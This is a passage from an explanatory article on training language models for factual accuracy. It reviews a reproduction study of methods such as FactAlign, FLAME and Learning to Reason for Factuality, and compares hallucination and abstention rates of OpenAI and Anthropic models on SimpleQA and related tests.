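A shift that affects every model equally doesn't invalidate a comparison between them, but some of the gaps between models also changed. With the open judge, FactAlign's lead over the untrained model on TruthfulQA shrank from 1.9 points to 0.3. On biographies, FLAME was slightly less precise than the untrained model under the standard setting, but slightly more precise when the evidence came from Wikipedia or when the filter removed irrelevant claims. A developer who reported only one of these settings could therefore show either a small gain or a small loss.

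### What the reproduction did not test

The reproductions differ from the original methods in ways that could hide real gains. For the common comparison, the researchers ran each method only once, with smaller budgets than in the original papers, and trained adapters, which may learn less than full training would. FLAME's main rule is to fine-tune the policy on its own answers to fact-seeking prompts, but the researchers reused data from their earlier reproduction, in which the answers came from Llama-2 70B and from people.

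*Learning to Reason for Factuality* first fine-tunes the model on 3,000 of its most accurate responses, and reports that this stage alone raised precision on Alpaca-Fact from 60.2% to 70.1%. When Amatya and colleagues repeated this stage on the same model with the released data, precision went from 61.8% to 61.6%. The shortened reinforcement learning can't explain this failure, because it comes after the fine-tuning.

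They also didn't repeat that paper's experiment with fixed pairs, in which fine-tuning followed by DPO raised average precision by almost 23 points. The paper used different versions of VeriScore for training and testing, but no humans checked the results. Until someone repeats that experiment, the evidence against preference pairs comes almost entirely from FLAME.

Other teams have had better results when they tested existing methods as baselines for their own. FactTune raised precision on biographies in experiments by Gu and colleagues, and FactAlign raised precision in every test by Chen and colleagues. These researchers had no reason to favor a rival method, but they graded biographies with FActScore or a similar metric, so the gains may partly reflect a similarity between the training labels and the test.

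Amatya and colleagues contacted the teams behind all five papers about discrepancies. Only the FAITH team had replied when the study came out. They supplied missing data for the retrieval stage and confirmed that one configuration file was lost.

### Larger and newer models

Training after the initial stage of text prediction can raise or lower the accuracy of much larger models, so the 8B results don't mean that accuracy is fixed at that stage. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Average precision was 44.7% for R1 and 55.0% for V3, and R1 also made fewer supported claims. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming neglected factual accuracy.

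OpenAI's models improved on this measure in 2025. Errors fell sharply from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, as described earlier. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, shows a smaller drop, from 12.9% of claims being wrong for GPT-4o to 9.6% for its faster successor, gpt-5-main. The number of correct claims per response also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9, so the newer model gave less detail.

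Using o3 as the baseline makes the larger improvement look better. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*, o3 and o4-mini made things up at least twice as often as earlier models in OpenAI's own tests. Some of GPT-5's gain may therefore have reversed an earlier decline in accuracy.

Results without web access give a better idea of what changed in the models themselves. OpenAI reported these shares for SimpleQA:

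| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in either comparison. The smaller model's errors fell by almost two thirds because it declined about half the questions, while its predecessor had answered nearly all of them. The improvement on short questions therefore came mostly from declining to answer. On longer answers, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, even without browsing, but the card's text doesn't give the number of correct claims in that test, so some of the drop could come from saying less.

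Newer models from Anthropic also combine high accuracy with frequent abstention. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified. On a harder test in 12 languages, it answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of questions and was wrong on 12.1%.

None of these gains can be credited to preference data. OpenAI's card says the company trained GPT-5 to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when relying on its own knowledge, but doesn't describe the data or the reward. The models being compared also differ in their initial training, their reasoning and possibly their size. The cause of the later drop in errors for GPT-5.6 Sol is equally uncertain.

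Isolating the effect of accuracy pairs requires training two copies of one large model that differ only in whether their preference data includes those pairs. Lin and colleagues made two such comparisons with Llama-2 70B, and the accuracy pairs added about two points to the FActScore for biographies. This is the most direct estimate of what the pairs add at that size, but Amatya and colleagues' study doesn't check it because they retrained only one model from each comparison.
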